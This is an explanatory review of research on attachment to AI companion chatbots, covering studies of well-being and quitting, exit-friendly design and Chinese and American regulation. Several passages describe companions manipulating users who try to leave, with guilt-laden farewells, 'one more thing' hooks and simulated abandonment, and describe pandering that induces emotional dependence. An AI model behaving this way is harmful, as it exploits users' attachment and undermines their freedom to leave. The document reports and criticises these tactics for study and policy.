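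Reverse causation could explain a good part of these results. Someone with suicidal thoughts has more painful things to confide than someone who is content, and may have nobody else to tell. In a 2025 version of Zhang and Zhao's paper, users with smaller social networks had lower well-being, but the researchers found no evidence that using chatbots for companionship made this association stronger or weaker. This complicates the idea that companions are especially bad for isolated people. *Living with AI Companions*, a year-long follow-up of Character.AI users, found that heavier use was associated with less time with people in person and, through that, lower well-being, but the effect was tiny (−0.02).

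Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, tried to deal with self-selection by finding comparable people who didn't use a companion. They identified Reddit users who had written about "my Replika" and collected everything they posted in the year before and the year after they first appeared in a Replika community. They did the same for people who posted about Alexa or Google Assistant, or in communities about films or cute animals. They then matched users who had written in similar ways beforehand, including about loneliness and depression. This left 1,984 Replika users, 5,657 assistant users and 6,770 others.

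The researchers used software trained on posts from a community for lonely people to estimate how much of each person's writing expressed loneliness. They report that such language increased among Replika users by 106% relative to assistant users and 63% relative to the others. The Replika users themselves hardly changed, despite these large percentages.

| Change after the first Replika post (or an equivalent date) | Replika users | Assistant users | Other users |
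|---|---|---|---|
| Language of loneliness | +0.03 | −0.47 | −0.30 |
| Language of suicidal thoughts | +0.12 | −0.10 | −0.17 |

Most of the difference in loneliness came from the comparison groups writing about it less, rather than from Replika users writing about it more. Replika may have kept its users from recovering as the others did, or the groups might have diverged anyway for reasons the matching missed. The standardized differences were small, at 0.19 and 0.14. This means a randomly chosen Replika user would score higher than a randomly chosen comparison user about 55% or 54% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

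The increase in suicidal language is more worrying, though its standardized differences were also small (0.12 and 0.19). Some of the increase may reflect the loss of a companion more than the use of one. The posts that identified these users date from January 2023 onwards, so for some users the year after the post probably included the removal of Replika's erotic role-play. People also often join a Replika community after they start using the app, so for them the "before" period already included some use.

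The researchers also interviewed 15 companion users, whose accounts suggest that companions can both displace human contact and encourage it. Some users found human relationships demanding compared with a companion that was always available. But one man who had run out of things to say to a friend rehearsed the conversation with a character who resembled her, and it helped. Another user said that when his companion advised him to look for more people, "there was no one with me".

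### Who is harmed, and how badly

The French trial is good evidence that daily personal conversations with general assistants make ordinary adults slightly worse off on average. Among users of companion chatbots, those who have few close relationships, use the chatbot heavily and confide in it are the most likely to be harmed, but the evidence can't separate the companion's effect on them from how they already felt. Moen describes a study of 1,200 Chinese students that fits this pattern. Students who felt supported by AI chatbots were less lonely eight weeks later, but only if they already had strong support from other people.

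The French result may not apply to companion users. Those who talk to a companion for four hours a night could be harmed more, because that can replace far more human contact than ten minutes a day with ChatGPT. But companion users chose their companions, often because they found them comforting, whereas many of the French participants may not have wanted to discuss their feelings with a machine. Having to do so every day might have made them feel worse than if they had chosen to.

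A small average effect can also hide serious harm to a few people. A drop of 0.06 standard deviations in life satisfaction could mean that everyone became slightly less satisfied, or that 6 people in 100 fell by a full standard deviation and the rest didn't change. In the first case, attachment would matter little for most users because they would have little harm to escape, but in the second it could keep a small group using a companion that was seriously harming them. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to report how many participants got much worse and whether they were the ones who had become attached.

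## Which users stay and which leave

If attachment keeps people with companions that harm them, attached users should leave less often than other users, even when they are doing badly. *Living with AI Companions*, the year-long survey of Character.AI users, comes closest to testing this because it recorded who had stopped.

### A year with Character.AI

Between September 2024 and September 2025, the researchers used Prolific to survey 1,182 adults in the United States. All had used Character.AI for more than a month and talked to at least three of its characters. An average of 12 months later, 439 of them answered a second survey. By then, 331 still used Character.AI and 108 had stopped.

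*Living with AI Companions* describes these 108 people in one place as having discontinued Character.AI and in another as no longer using chatbots. If they had only left Character.AI, some of them may have switched to another companion instead of quitting chatbots altogether.

The researchers checked whether people's answers in the first survey predicted who would still be a user, and they report the results as odds ratios. The odds of staying are the number of people who stay divided by the number who leave, here 331 to 108, or about 3 to 1. An odds ratio is one group's odds divided by another's, so a ratio of 1 means the groups have the same odds, and a ratio of 2 means the first group's odds are twice the second's.

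| Answer in the first survey | Odds ratio for staying | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Intensity of use | 1.95 | 1.45 to 2.64 |
| Companionship as the main reason for use | 1.03 | 0.81 to 1.31 |
| Willingness to confide in chatbots | 0.85 | 0.66 to 1.09 |
| Length of time as a user | 1.06 | 0.83 to 1.35 |

Only intensity made a detectable difference. The odds ratio of 1.95 appears to compare people one standard deviation apart in intensity. If a typical user has about a 75% chance of staying (odds of 3 to 1), a user one standard deviation above average in intensity has about an 86% chance (odds of about 6 to 1), so the ratio doesn't mean that heavier users were twice as likely to stay. A user one standard deviation below average would have about a 61% chance, so most light users were probably still there a year later too.

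People who mainly wanted companionship were no more likely to stay than people who used chatbots for other reasons, such as entertainment. The researchers got much the same result when they identified these people from their own descriptions of their relationships with chatbots. People who found it easier to confide in chatbots were, if anything, slightly more likely to leave.

These results are limited evidence against attachment as a barrier, because wanting companionship is a motive, and someone can want it from a chatbot without finding it. The odds ratios also compare people whose use was equally intense. Suppose two people each spend two hours a night on Character.AI and would be equally sorry to lose it, but one says she uses it mainly for companionship and the other says mainly for entertainment. The study suggests they are about equally likely to stay. If wanting companionship led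 the first person to spend two hours a night there, the comparison leaves out that part of the motive's effect.

Some evidence supports such an indirect route. People who used chatbots mainly for companionship at the start used them more intensely a year later, and those who used them intensely at the start later used them more for companionship. Among the 331 who stayed, the number whose descriptions of their chatbots involved companionship rose from 173 to 217.

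Non-binary participants were much more likely than women to have stopped (an odds ratio of 0.35 for staying). The second survey included only about 38 of them, and the researchers don't explain the difference.

### What the intensity score measured

The intensity score combines seven questions, only some of which are about how much people used the chatbots. One is about how much time they spend chatting each day, and two are about whether chatbots are part of their everyday activity and routine. Another is about how many chatbots they feel at ease discussing private matters with, and one is about whether they are proud to tell people about their use.

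The other two questions are close to separation distress. Participants rated whether they felt out of touch when they hadn't talked to the chatbots for a while, and whether they would be sorry if the chatbots were no longer available. In the first survey, answers on a seven-point scale averaged 3.5 for feeling out of touch and 5.0 for being sorry. On the whole, people expected to be sorry to lose the chatbots but did not feel uneasy going without them for a while.

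The odds ratio of 1.95 could reflect habit, attachment or both. Heavy users of almost any product are more likely than light users to still be using it a year later, even without an emotional bond. The researchers could partly separate habit from attachment by checking whether, among people who spend the same amount of time chatting, the answers about feeling sorry and out of touch predict who stays.

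Even that would not fully test attachment, because the intensity score doesn't cover where people turn when they are upset. Its question about being sorry also refers to character chatbots in general, so a person could agree with it just as she might agree with the same question about a favorite television channel.

The researchers also did not ask whether anyone had wanted to leave, so the 331 people who stayed may include some who had deleted the app several times and others who had never considered leaving.

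### Whether unhappy users left

The researchers measured well-being in both surveys with six questions about life satisfaction, good and bad feelings, loneliness, support and belonging. But they didn't test whether well-being predicted who stayed. The study therefore doesn't show whether unhappy users were more likely to leave, or more likely to stay because the chatbots comforted them.

They did find that people who used chatbots more intensely at the start tended to do so a year later (a coefficient of 0.42), and that more intense use at that point went with slightly lower well-being (−0.08), even after adjusting for well-being at the start. Part of this link was the tiny effect described in the previous section, in which more intense users spent less time with people in person (−0.17), and more time in person went with higher well-being (0.14).

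Since the second survey measured current use, time with people and current well-being all at once, the order of events is uncertain.

Average life satisfaction was 4.99 out of 7 in the first survey and 4.41 among the 439 people who returned for the second. People with lower well-being were more likely to return, so the difference does not necessarily mean that individuals became less satisfied.

### The people missing from the second survey

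The study lost 743 of its 1,182 participants. About 700 of them were no longer active on Prolific, so the researchers couldn't contact them. Roughly nine in ten of the people they could still reach answered. Most of the missing people had therefore not refused to talk about their chatbot use.

The heaviest users, who matter most to questions about attachment, were the least likely to answer the second survey. The odds of answering fell by more than a third for each standard deviation increase in intensity. If many of the missing heavy users had quit, the study overstates how strongly intensity predicts staying, and if most had continued, it may understate it. The researchers corrected their other models of later use for who returned, but they report no correction term for the model of who stayed.

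A study could group users by both attachment and harm to test more directly whether attachment keeps harmed users from leaving. The figures below are invented.

| Share still using the companion after a year | Weakly attached | Strongly attached |
|---|---|---|
| Users who are doing well | 75% | 85% |
| Users whom the companion is harming | 40% | 80% |

In this example, harm drives away many weakly attached users but few strongly attached ones, which is the lock-in effect that marketing researchers looked for among dissatisfied customers. If the bottom right figure were 50%, strongly attached users would still stay more often, but harm would drive away as many of them as weakly attached users. An overall odds ratio for attachment can't distinguish these two situations. They would also have been hard to distinguish in the Character.AI study, because only 108 people left, and an even split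 would put 27 in each of the four groups.

### Paying people to stop

Surveys like this one show who happens to leave. Zhao and colleagues instead ran an experiment from May to July 2026, randomly assigning 306 people to give up AI assistants for 14 days and 319 for one day. They found that ChatGPT users became slightly less lonely without AI assistants.

The researchers first screened 7,900 ChatGPT users in the United States. To qualify, people had to use ChatGPT as their main assistant for at least 15 minutes a day, have used it for at least a month and use Chrome as their main browser. They also had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week. The paper reports that 2,895 people were willing, and 1,250 met all the requirements.

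The experiment therefore excluded anyone who would not stop for that price. Some of them may have needed ChatGPT for work, but anyone who couldn't bear two weeks without an AI companion would also have been excluded. Most participants had no such bond. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84% of them, a fifth had never used AI for social purposes, and only 3.2% of the conversations collected concerned relationships or personal reflection.

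A browser extension blocked 36 AI services. It also checked each person's list of recent ChatGPT conversations, which would reveal messages sent from a phone. Someone who used a different assistant on a phone could go undetected unless they admitted it. People who kept to the two-week ban received an $80 bonus, while the one-day group could earn $5.71. OpenAI funded the payments but had no role in the design or analysis.

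Among people who completed the final survey, 81% of the two-week group (214 of 263) kept to the ban, compared with 92% of the one-day group (217 of 237). If the two-week group had broken the ban at the one-day group's rate of about 8% a day, only 29% would have lasted 14 days. The bigger bonus probably helped more of them last, and going without AI may get easier after the first day. Another 43 people in the two-week group never completed the final survey, and if all of them had broken the ban, the group's success rate would be 70%.

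Loneliness in the two-week group fell by 0.10 standard deviations relative to the one-day group. These participants also met more people in person and felt more supported, though their mood and general well-being didn't detectably change. Some asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas when they would normally have asked ChatGPT. Asked how their social interactions had changed, about 42% described an improvement and another 42% little or no change. If so many people notice little or no difference after two weeks away, few are likely to give up an assistant because it makes them lonely.

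Two weeks after the ban ended, the two-week group was still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations. Its members also reported spending much less time on AI than the one-day group did (a difference of 0.43 standard deviations).

ChatGPT's own records, which 326 people agreed to share, don't clearly support this. In the two weeks after the ban, the two-week group spent an average of 68 fewer minutes on ChatGPT than in the two weeks before the experiment, or about five minutes a day, and sent about four fewer messages. Neither change differed detectably from the one-day group's. People may have overestimated how much they had cut down, or said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. The records also cover fewer people and vary a lot from one person to the next, so a real reduction could have gone undetected.

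A two-week break is also easier than quitting because participants knew that ChatGPT would still be there afterwards. The experiment shows that many people who use AI for work can stop for a while if they are paid. Researchers could repeat it with companion users, offering each person a range of payments to find out how much they would need to be paid to stop. If attached users asked for far more than equally heavy users who weren't attached, that would be good evidence that attachment makes leaving harder.

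### Teenagers who tried to quit

The stories that most resemble being trapped come from people who say they want to stop. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives*, a study from Drexel University, collected such stories from Character.AI's main Reddit community. The researchers searched posts from January 2023 to early April 2025 for words such as "addict", "attach", "unhealthy" and "quit". They used a language model to pick out posts that seemed to come from 13- to 17-year-olds and removed irrelevant ones by hand, which left 318 posts from 291 accounts.

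| What the post described | Posts | Share of 318 |
|---|---|---|
| Frustration at their own use, often at being unable to stop | 60 | 19% |
| Attachment to one or more bots | 43 | 14% |
| Asking how to quit | 36 | 11% |
| Using it less after new friendships, relationships or other priorities | 18 | 6% |
| Giving it up because of censorship | 17 | 5% |
| Quitting and then going back | 15 | 5% |
| Trying similar sites | 6 | 2% |
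| Still thinking about it after quitting | 5 | 2% |

The 15 posts about going back are the clearest evidence of failed attempts to leave. One teenager had deleted the app countless times and reinstalled it whenever they felt low. A 15-year-old who wanted to live a normal life kept reinstalling it soon after trying to quit. Returning to the app when feeling low is a sign of emotional dependence, so the first teenager might have been just as satisfied with another comforting chatbot.

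Other posts involve a bond more clearly. One user had deleted Character.AI despite being attached to its characters, and still thought about them every day and felt guilty for abandoning them. Another had tried similar apps, but found switching painful because they regretted leaving behind the character they cared about most.

More posts described leaving or cutting down because something else had changed. One teenager who got a boyfriend saw no reason to keep role-playing with a bot. Another stopped feeling the urge after spending more time with friends. Some left because the company's filters made the chats dull, including one who quit when the filters began blocking hugs. These departures fit the investment model, since the teenagers' alternatives had improved or their satisfaction had fallen. They also suggest that some teenagers stay because they lack companionship, as Ben did in the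 earlier example, and can leave once they find it.

The counts can't show how often attempts to quit succeed, because the researchers searched for words people use when struggling. Someone who relapsed after posting would also count as having quit.

In about a quarter of these 318 posts, which the researchers had selected because they were about overreliance, teenagers described turning to AI companions for mental health advice or to cope with isolation. Neuroscience News' *Teens Struggle to Break Up with Their AI Chatbots* wrongly applies this figure to teenagers in general, listing as a key fact that about 25% of them use AI companions for these reasons.

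### Attachment or addiction

The Drexel researchers compared the posts with a common model of behavioral addiction that has six components.

- **Salience.** The activity dominates a person's thoughts and daily life.
- **Mood modification.** The person uses it to feel better.
- **Tolerance.** The person needs more of it to get the same effect.
- **Withdrawal.** The person feels bad without it.
- **Conflict.** It interferes with other parts of life, or the person feels torn about it.
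- **Relapse.** The person stops and then goes back.

The researchers found all six criteria for addiction in the posts as a whole, though not necessarily in any one teenager. They counted attachment to a bot as salience, and distress over a changed or deleted bot as withdrawal. Addiction and attachment are therefore hard to tell apart, because much of the same evidence counts toward both. A woman in love with her husband thinks about him often, feels better after talking to him and is miserable when he is away for a month. She meets three of the six criteria, but few people would call her addicted.

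Studies of adults also have trouble separating addiction from ordinary attachment. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, a 2025 review by Smith, Bradbury and Karney, describes a survey of 123 Replika users in which people who rated the relationship more highly also reported more signs of dependence, including withdrawal symptoms. Good relationships with a chatbot may be addictive, or people may simply miss a companion more when they value it more. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* likewise compares users' grief and anger after Replika removed erotic role-play to withdrawal, while noting that the pattern may not be clinically diagnosable. These reactions could also be ordinary grief over losing a partner.

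Two other reviews are cautious about calling these patterns disorders. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* notes that addiction to social chatbots has no official clinical diagnosis, although some researchers adapt the psychiatric criteria for other behavioral addictions to it. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* concludes that the evidence doesn't establish emotional dependency on companions as a clinical disorder. The teenagers who kept reinstalling Character.AI may still be right about their own difficulty, but there is no agreement on how severe such difficulty must be to count as a disorder, or how to tell it from a strong bond or heavy use.

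Where researchers set the threshold can make dependence look very common. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a questionnaire study of 1,000 users in which 76% showed light to moderate dependence, a category too broad to help much in identifying the few who can't stop.

*When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, a 2026 editorial that proposes a condition called AI attachment dysregulation, draws a more useful distinction between practical dependence and relational reliance. Practical dependence means needing an AI's help, for example with writing. Losing that help can disrupt someone's life even if they have no emotional bond with the AI. Relational reliance is tied to a familiar partner, so an equally capable replacement may not make up for the loss. Many of the people in the ChatGPT experiment probably had some practical dependence, while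 the teenager who missed a particular character showed relational reliance. The editorial presents the condition as a hypothesis for researchers to test, and no treatment for it has been validated.

### What being unable to leave would require

Researchers would first need evidence that someone wants to leave before they could show that attachment makes her unable to. Guilt about a habit isn't enough, since many people feel guilty about things they don't intend to give up. One teenager in the Drexel study wondered whether heavy use was really bad if it brought joy. A person who has decided on balance to keep using a companion is not trapped, even if the decision is a poor one.

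She would also have to make serious attempts and fail. Deleting an app in a bad mood and reinstalling it that evening is weak evidence, but doing so ten times over a year, after blocking the site and telling a friend, is much stronger. Offering her money to stop can help show how much control she has. If she would stop for $80, she can stop in at least one sense. But people addicted to drugs often use less when someone pays them to abstain, so responding to money doesn't rule out addiction.

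Finally, the bond would have to be the reason she failed to quit. She might instead go back because she is lonely and has nobody else to talk to, or because a notification sets off an urge. The bond is a more likely explanation if she returns to one particular companion, turns down others that are just as good, and has friends she could see instead. Comparing her with less attached people who are trying equally hard to quit would make the case stronger.

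The three studies measured different parts of this.

| | Character.AI survey | ChatGPT experiment | Teenagers' posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wish to leave | Not measured | Willing to stop temporarily for pay | Described in many posts |
| Attempts to leave | Not measured | Assigned by the researchers | Described in some posts |
| Attachment | Mixed with habit in one score | Mostly use for work | Described in 43 posts |
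| Harm | Well-being, but not as a predictor of leaving | Loneliness | Described by the posters |
| Whether they left | Asked after about a year | Checked for up to 14 days | Known only if they posted about it |

None of these studies measured attachment in people who wanted to quit and then followed them to see who succeeded. The Drexel posts come closest to describing people who were unable to quit, but each was written at a single moment, and few of the posters' later decisions are known.

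Attachment can also be a switching barrier for people who are able to leave, because a barrier only has to make leaving hard enough that some people stay longer than they otherwise would. In a university press release reprinted by Neuroscience News, Matt Namvarpour, the Drexel study's first author, said that stepping away from a chatbot "can feel like distancing from something meaningful". That feeling could keep a teenager on Character.AI for months after they first want to stop, even if they delete it for good on the sixth attempt.

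## How leaving can be made easier

Ana, the imaginary user who knows her companion is bad for her but can't bear to lose it, would gain 6 points by leaving and lose 9. Losing the relationship accounts for 7 of those 9 points, so she would stay even if the company made cancellation instant and refunded what she had spent. If that loss fell below 4 points, she would leave even if nothing else changed. Companies already know how to build a cancel button, but ways of making the loss less painful are mostly still proposals.

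### Cancelling, deleting and exporting

Easy cancellation helps people who have already decided to leave. It would do little for the user who kept renewing a paid plan because losing access felt unbearable, and who presumably knew how to cancel.

Namvarpour and colleagues apply a broader principle, "ease of exit", that users should be able to pause, reset or end a relationship with a companion without pressure or loss of control. The principle is part of a chatbot design framework under which designers should also consider users' wider needs, avoid exploiting attachment, and make companions warm without misleading users about what the companions are.

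The controls would be part of a "companion harness", the software around a language model that chooses which memories the model receives and checks its replies before the user sees them. A pause would stop new conversations but keep the user's data. A reset would erase the parts of the shared history the user selected, and a transfer would carry over only the memories and traits the user wanted to keep.

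Pausing an account would suit someone like the Replika user who would not delete his for fear of erasing his friend. But a pause keeps the companion available, which is a problem for teenagers who delete an app and reinstall it whenever they feel low. A company could let users set the length of a pause in advance and refuse to lift it early, much as betting sites let gamblers bar themselves. Deletion makes it harder to return to the same companion, but attached users dread that step most.

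Poonsiriwong and colleagues want apps to let users export their conversations in open, readable formats. They mainly intend the export as a keepsake that helps people make sense of a relationship after it ends. But a user can also load the file into another app and continue the relationship there.

### Making the loss easier to bear

When Poonsiriwong and colleagues studied the major companion platforms, none had a deliberately designed ending. They drew screens for an imaginary app to show what one might look like. The app's companion is a cloud, because clouds form and disperse. The screens illustrate four principles.

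One way to make leaving easier is to design for closure and avoid ambiguous loss, a loss the person can neither confirm nor rule out, as when a companion still answers but seems like someone else. On one screen, after a user has done something difficult, such as contacting a friend despite social anxiety, the app invites her to consider ending the connection. On another, the companion proposes the ending itself and tells her that she will keep the skills she has practiced. A shared ceremony then acknowledges that the companion mattered, while stating that it was not real and no substitute for people.

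"Restoration, not rumination" draws on a theory that mourners cope best when they alternate between facing a loss and getting on with life. The app marks the end of one chapter, then shows the user how she has used what she learned with family or classmates. This might help people who keep reloading old conversations, hoping to recover a companion.

"Practice, not artificial intimacy" describes an app that presents role-play as a rehearsal for something specific, such as approaching a new friend at lunch. The app keeps a labeled exit button on the screen and asks afterwards what the user learned. This design could make leaving easier by preventing a strong bond from forming, but it comes too late to help someone who already loves a character.

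Finally, "relatedness, not dependency" directs the user towards other people. The app suggests a friend she hasn't spoken to for a while and lets her write the message immediately. Poonsiriwong and colleagues warn that without this step, users may move on to another AI companion even after a well-designed ending. Ben, who knew nobody in his new town, needs human contact more than a ceremony, but a button for messaging friends won't help him much if he has none nearby. The researchers acknowledge that some users have no human relationships to move on to.

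The screens have two possible problems. The invitation to leave comes after a user has made progress with other people, so the most isolated users might never receive it. Users may also feel that a companion proposing an ending is breaking up with them. In the researchers' Reddit data, people who thought their companion had left them described moderate to intense distress. An ending that the user starts and controls is probably safer.

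Even then, a farewell can backfire, as it did for the Replika user whose last conversation made her doubt her decision to leave. Users should be able to leave without saying goodbye, and if they do say goodbye, the companion should accept it.

When a company changes a companion's model, Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest running the old and new models side by side for a time, or adding a "sunset mode" in which the companion talks about the coming change. They also want companies to assess how users are likely to experience a change before making it. Someone who wants to quit could also do so gradually, with a daily limit that falls each week. But some people prefer a clean break, like the user who allowed herself no last message and no replacement character. She said of what helped her most, "I did not stay alone in my own head with it."

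Nobody has tested whether any of these designs helps people leave. Poonsiriwong and colleagues acknowledge that their screens are untested, and Namvarpour and colleagues only propose experiments, such as comparing the same companion with and without a harness. The closest evidence is the earlier finding that people feel less loss when they know a conversation with an AI is about to end. This supports warning users in advance, but ending one conversation is a much smaller loss than ending a two-year relationship.

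### Stopping pressure at the exit

Under the ease-of-exit principle, a companion should not express jealousy, neediness or distress when a user leaves. Namvarpour and colleagues suggest that the harness could flag farewells that use guilt, fear of missing out or claims that the companion will suffer. Companies can evidently avoid such farewells, as the wellness app Flourish did.

A ban on displays of distress would not cover the most effective tactic in the farewell experiments, the promise of "one more thing". A rule that the conversation must stop when the user asks would cover both tactics. Either rule might save a user only a minute or two per session, and there is no evidence yet that it would help her quit. The case for either rule depends more on users in long relationships with their companions, which the experiments didn't cover.

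### What Chinese law requires

China has gone furthest in regulating how people leave AI companions. In April 2026, five government agencies issued rules that took effect on July 15. *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a translation by the Japanese law firm シティユーワ法律事務所, gives the full text. The rules cover services that imitate a person's character and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. They exclude customer service, work assistants and similar tools that don't provide this kind of interaction.

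Article 19, which deals most directly with leaving, requires providers to offer a convenient way to leave, to stop promptly when a user asks to leave by voice, keyword or on-screen control, and not to obstruct her by continuing the interaction. An earlier draft, which Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes, banned such obstruction only for "emotional companionship services", which it did not define. The final article applies to every service the rules cover.

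Read literally, Article 19 would prohibit "one more thing" as well as "Please don't leave". But it is less clear whether an ordinary goodbye, such as "I think I'll log off now", counts as a request to stop the service. The article concerns ending a session and doesn't mention canceling a subscription or what an app may show someone who is deleting her account. However, a warning about losing "the love that we shared" might fall under a separate ban on psychological manipulation.

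Article 16 makes switching and quitting easier by requiring providers to let users copy and delete their chat records. It sets no file format and does not require a company to hand over a character's description or make the character work in another app, so Xinhua (2026), the Chinese state news agency, overstates the rules when it describes them as giving users full control over their personal data. Article 16 also forbids companies to share conversations with third parties without the user's consent, or to train models on sensitive personal information in them without separate consent, unless other laws allow it.

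Article 20 requires notice before a service closes, or a prompt announcement if advance notice is impossible, but sets no minimum notice period. As worded, it also wouldn't apply when a company keeps the service open but changes the companion's personality, as Replika did in 2023.

Other articles address dependence itself. Article 8 prohibits providers from pandering to users so much that they induce emotional dependence or addiction and damage users' real relationships, and from manipulating users into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests. Article 10 bars providers from making it a goal of the service to replace social contact or induce dependence. These provisions could keep some users from becoming so attached that leaving is hard, but they don't specifically help users who are already dependent to leave.

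Under Article 18, a provider that notices signs of dependence must remind the user that she is talking to an AI. It must also remind every user about the time after each two hours of continuous use. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists the time reminder as if it applied only to users who seem dependent, but the article has no such limit. Someone who talks to a companion for ninety minutes a night would never see the time reminder. The reminder that the companion is an AI may not achieve much either. In the posts that Namvarpour and colleagues studied, knowing this did not prevent guilt or grief.

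The fines are small. Where no other law sets a penalty, a company that refuses to correct a violation, or commits a serious one, faces a fine of up to 100,000 yuan (about $15,000), or up to twice that if someone's life or health is harmed. But regulators can also order the company to stop providing the service, which matters far more to a company like ByteDance. Its chatbot Doubao had about 345 million monthly users in March 2026, according to Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* (2026).

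Providers must also assess the safety of their services before launch, and again if they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. As Just Security notes, emotional dependence is not a separate category in that assessment. A regulator would have to infer it from figures such as how long people use the service.

### What American law leaves out

American states have focused on disclosure and crises. California's SB 243, signed in 2025, requires companies to tell users that a companion is an AI when a reasonable person might think otherwise, and to have procedures to prevent it from producing content about suicide or self-harm. For users the company knows are minors, it also requires a break reminder every three hours and safeguards against sexually explicit material. New York's S3008C requires companies to detect suicidal thoughts, refer users to crisis services and remind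 them that they are talking to a computer.

As Just Security describes them, neither law gives users a right to export a companion or prohibits a companion from pleading with users to stay. The break reminder might prompt a user to end a session, but it applies only to minors.

From January 1, 2027, laws in Oregon and Washington will restrict some manipulative tactics aimed at minors, including messages that simulate abandonment. The restriction probably covers a message like "You're just going to leave?" but may not cover a friendly promise of more to come. Adults get no such protection, and no American law has a general rule against inducing emotional dependence in them.

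| Law | Provisions that bear on leaving | Other main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| China, in force since July 2026 | Stop when asked; copy and delete chats; notice before closure | Limits on inducing dependence; AI and time reminders; crisis intervention |
| California SB 243 | None directly | AI disclosure; suicide procedures; break reminders and sexual content limits for minors |
| New York S3008C | None directly | AI disclosure; crisis referrals |
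| Oregon SB 1546 and Washington HB 2225, from January 2027 | Limits on simulated abandonment, for minors only | Suicide, self-harm and sexual exploitation |

In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, ordered seven companies to explain how they assess the safety of companion chatbots, limit harm to children, and tell users and parents about the risks. The companies included OpenAI and Meta. Nearly a year later, Just Security reported that the inquiry had not led to a rule, settlement or enforcement action. None of the questions Just Security lists is about how users leave.

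### Whether users should be able to take a companion with them

Portability lets users leave a bad product without losing the companion they are attached to. Someone whose companion has started insulting her could move its memories to a gentler model. If many users could do this, companies would also have a reason to treat users better, since attachment to a companion would no longer keep users with the company that runs it. A user who has a copy of the memories also has some protection if the service closes.

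The argument against portability is that it preserves the dependence. A user who loses sleep talking to her companion until four in the morning can do the same on another app. Namvarpour and colleagues caution that greater ownership might also intensify attachment or make a later loss feel more personal. Poonsiriwong and colleagues recommend export but also describe users who move their histories from platform to platform in repeated, failed attempts at repair.

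Both effects can occur at once. Suppose Dana and Ella each have a companion that gives 8 points of comfort. Its insults do 4 points of harm and late nights talking to it do 3, so staying is worth 1. A gentler companion would be worth 5, because it would remove the insults but not the late nights. Quitting is also worth 5. Each woman would gain 4 points from either change, not counting the difficulty of leaving.

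| Invented scores | Dana | Ella |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of quitting | 9 | 3 |
| Cost of switching without export | 6 | 6 |
| Cost of switching with export | 2 | 2 |
| Decision without export | Stays | Quits |
| Decision with export | Switches | Switches |

Export lets Dana get away from the insults. Without it, she would have put up with them, because either way of leaving would have made her lose more than she gained. But export also leads Ella to switch when she would otherwise have quit and got her sleep back. By her own estimate, she is better off, because switching leaves her 2 points ahead and quitting only 1. But if she underestimates the harm from the late nights, export has made it easier for her to make a mistake.

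Nobody knows how many users resemble Ella. Refusing export would be an unreliable way to help her, because determined users already copy conversations by hand. It would also most disadvantage people with long histories or little technical skill. A better compromise would be to let anyone export their conversations on request, but not to promote this option to someone who has just said she wants to quit.

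### Whether to ban companions

The Chinese rules forbid virtual partners and relatives for minors but do not ban companions for adults, and Article 6 encourages services that keep older people company. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent nevertheless closed their features for custom characters. For adults who lost a companion as a result, the effect was much the same as a ban. Just Security attributes the closures to the vagueness of "sustained emotional interaction", which left companies to judge what was allowed.

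A ban could help people whom gentler measures don't help. If attachment keeps Ana from leaving, even a well-designed option to leave won't help her much. The pain of losing a companion may also fade, while the benefits of being without it continue. If Ana's scores cover one year, losing the companion lowers her total by 9 points once but raises it by 6 points every year, so she comes out ahead during the second year, assuming she does spend her evenings with friends. A ban also prevents new bonds from forming, which matters most for children. Just Security reports that some Chinese parents were relieved by the closures.

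*价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛艳艳, 2026), which compares the Chinese draft with the California and New York laws, argues that American law lets adults decide how far a relationship with an AI should go and leaves them to bear the consequences, except in extreme cases such as suicide. Chinese regulation treats users as vulnerable and the relationship as a matter for society. A ban is easier to justify on the Chinese view, but it still has to do more good than harm.

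The main drawback of a ban is that it also takes companions away from people who were not being harmed. It treats a widow who chats for twenty minutes after dinner the same as someone who has stopped going to work. The title of TechRadar's *‘Being heard and accepted, even by a machine, can be meaningful’* quotes a therapist who was asked whether other countries should follow China. Some of the companions that Chinese users lost imitated dead relatives. Ben would also lose his comfort and gain little.

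Closing a feature on the largest platforms does not necessarily stop people from using AI companions either. Smaller apps kept running after July 15, and ByteDance sent Doubao users to Maoxiang, its companion app. An attached user may therefore switch to a less careful company instead of quitting. Children can also get around age limits. Maoxiang's mode for minors offers only four characters, all teachers or tutors, but a child can avoid it by registering with an adult's identity number or phone number.

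Short of a full ban, regulators could close a risky feature to new users and let existing users keep it for a fixed period, with data export and help for those who want to quit. Replika did part of this in 2023, when it restored erotic role-play only for people who had joined before the removal. A phased closure would prevent new attachments without breaking every existing one at once, but people already in serious trouble would keep the companion for longer. For adults, that risk seems better than a sudden closure, because the average harm looks small in the trials so far. The case for banning virtual partners is stronger for children, because they are less able to judge the consequences and an early ban would spare them a bond they would later have to break.
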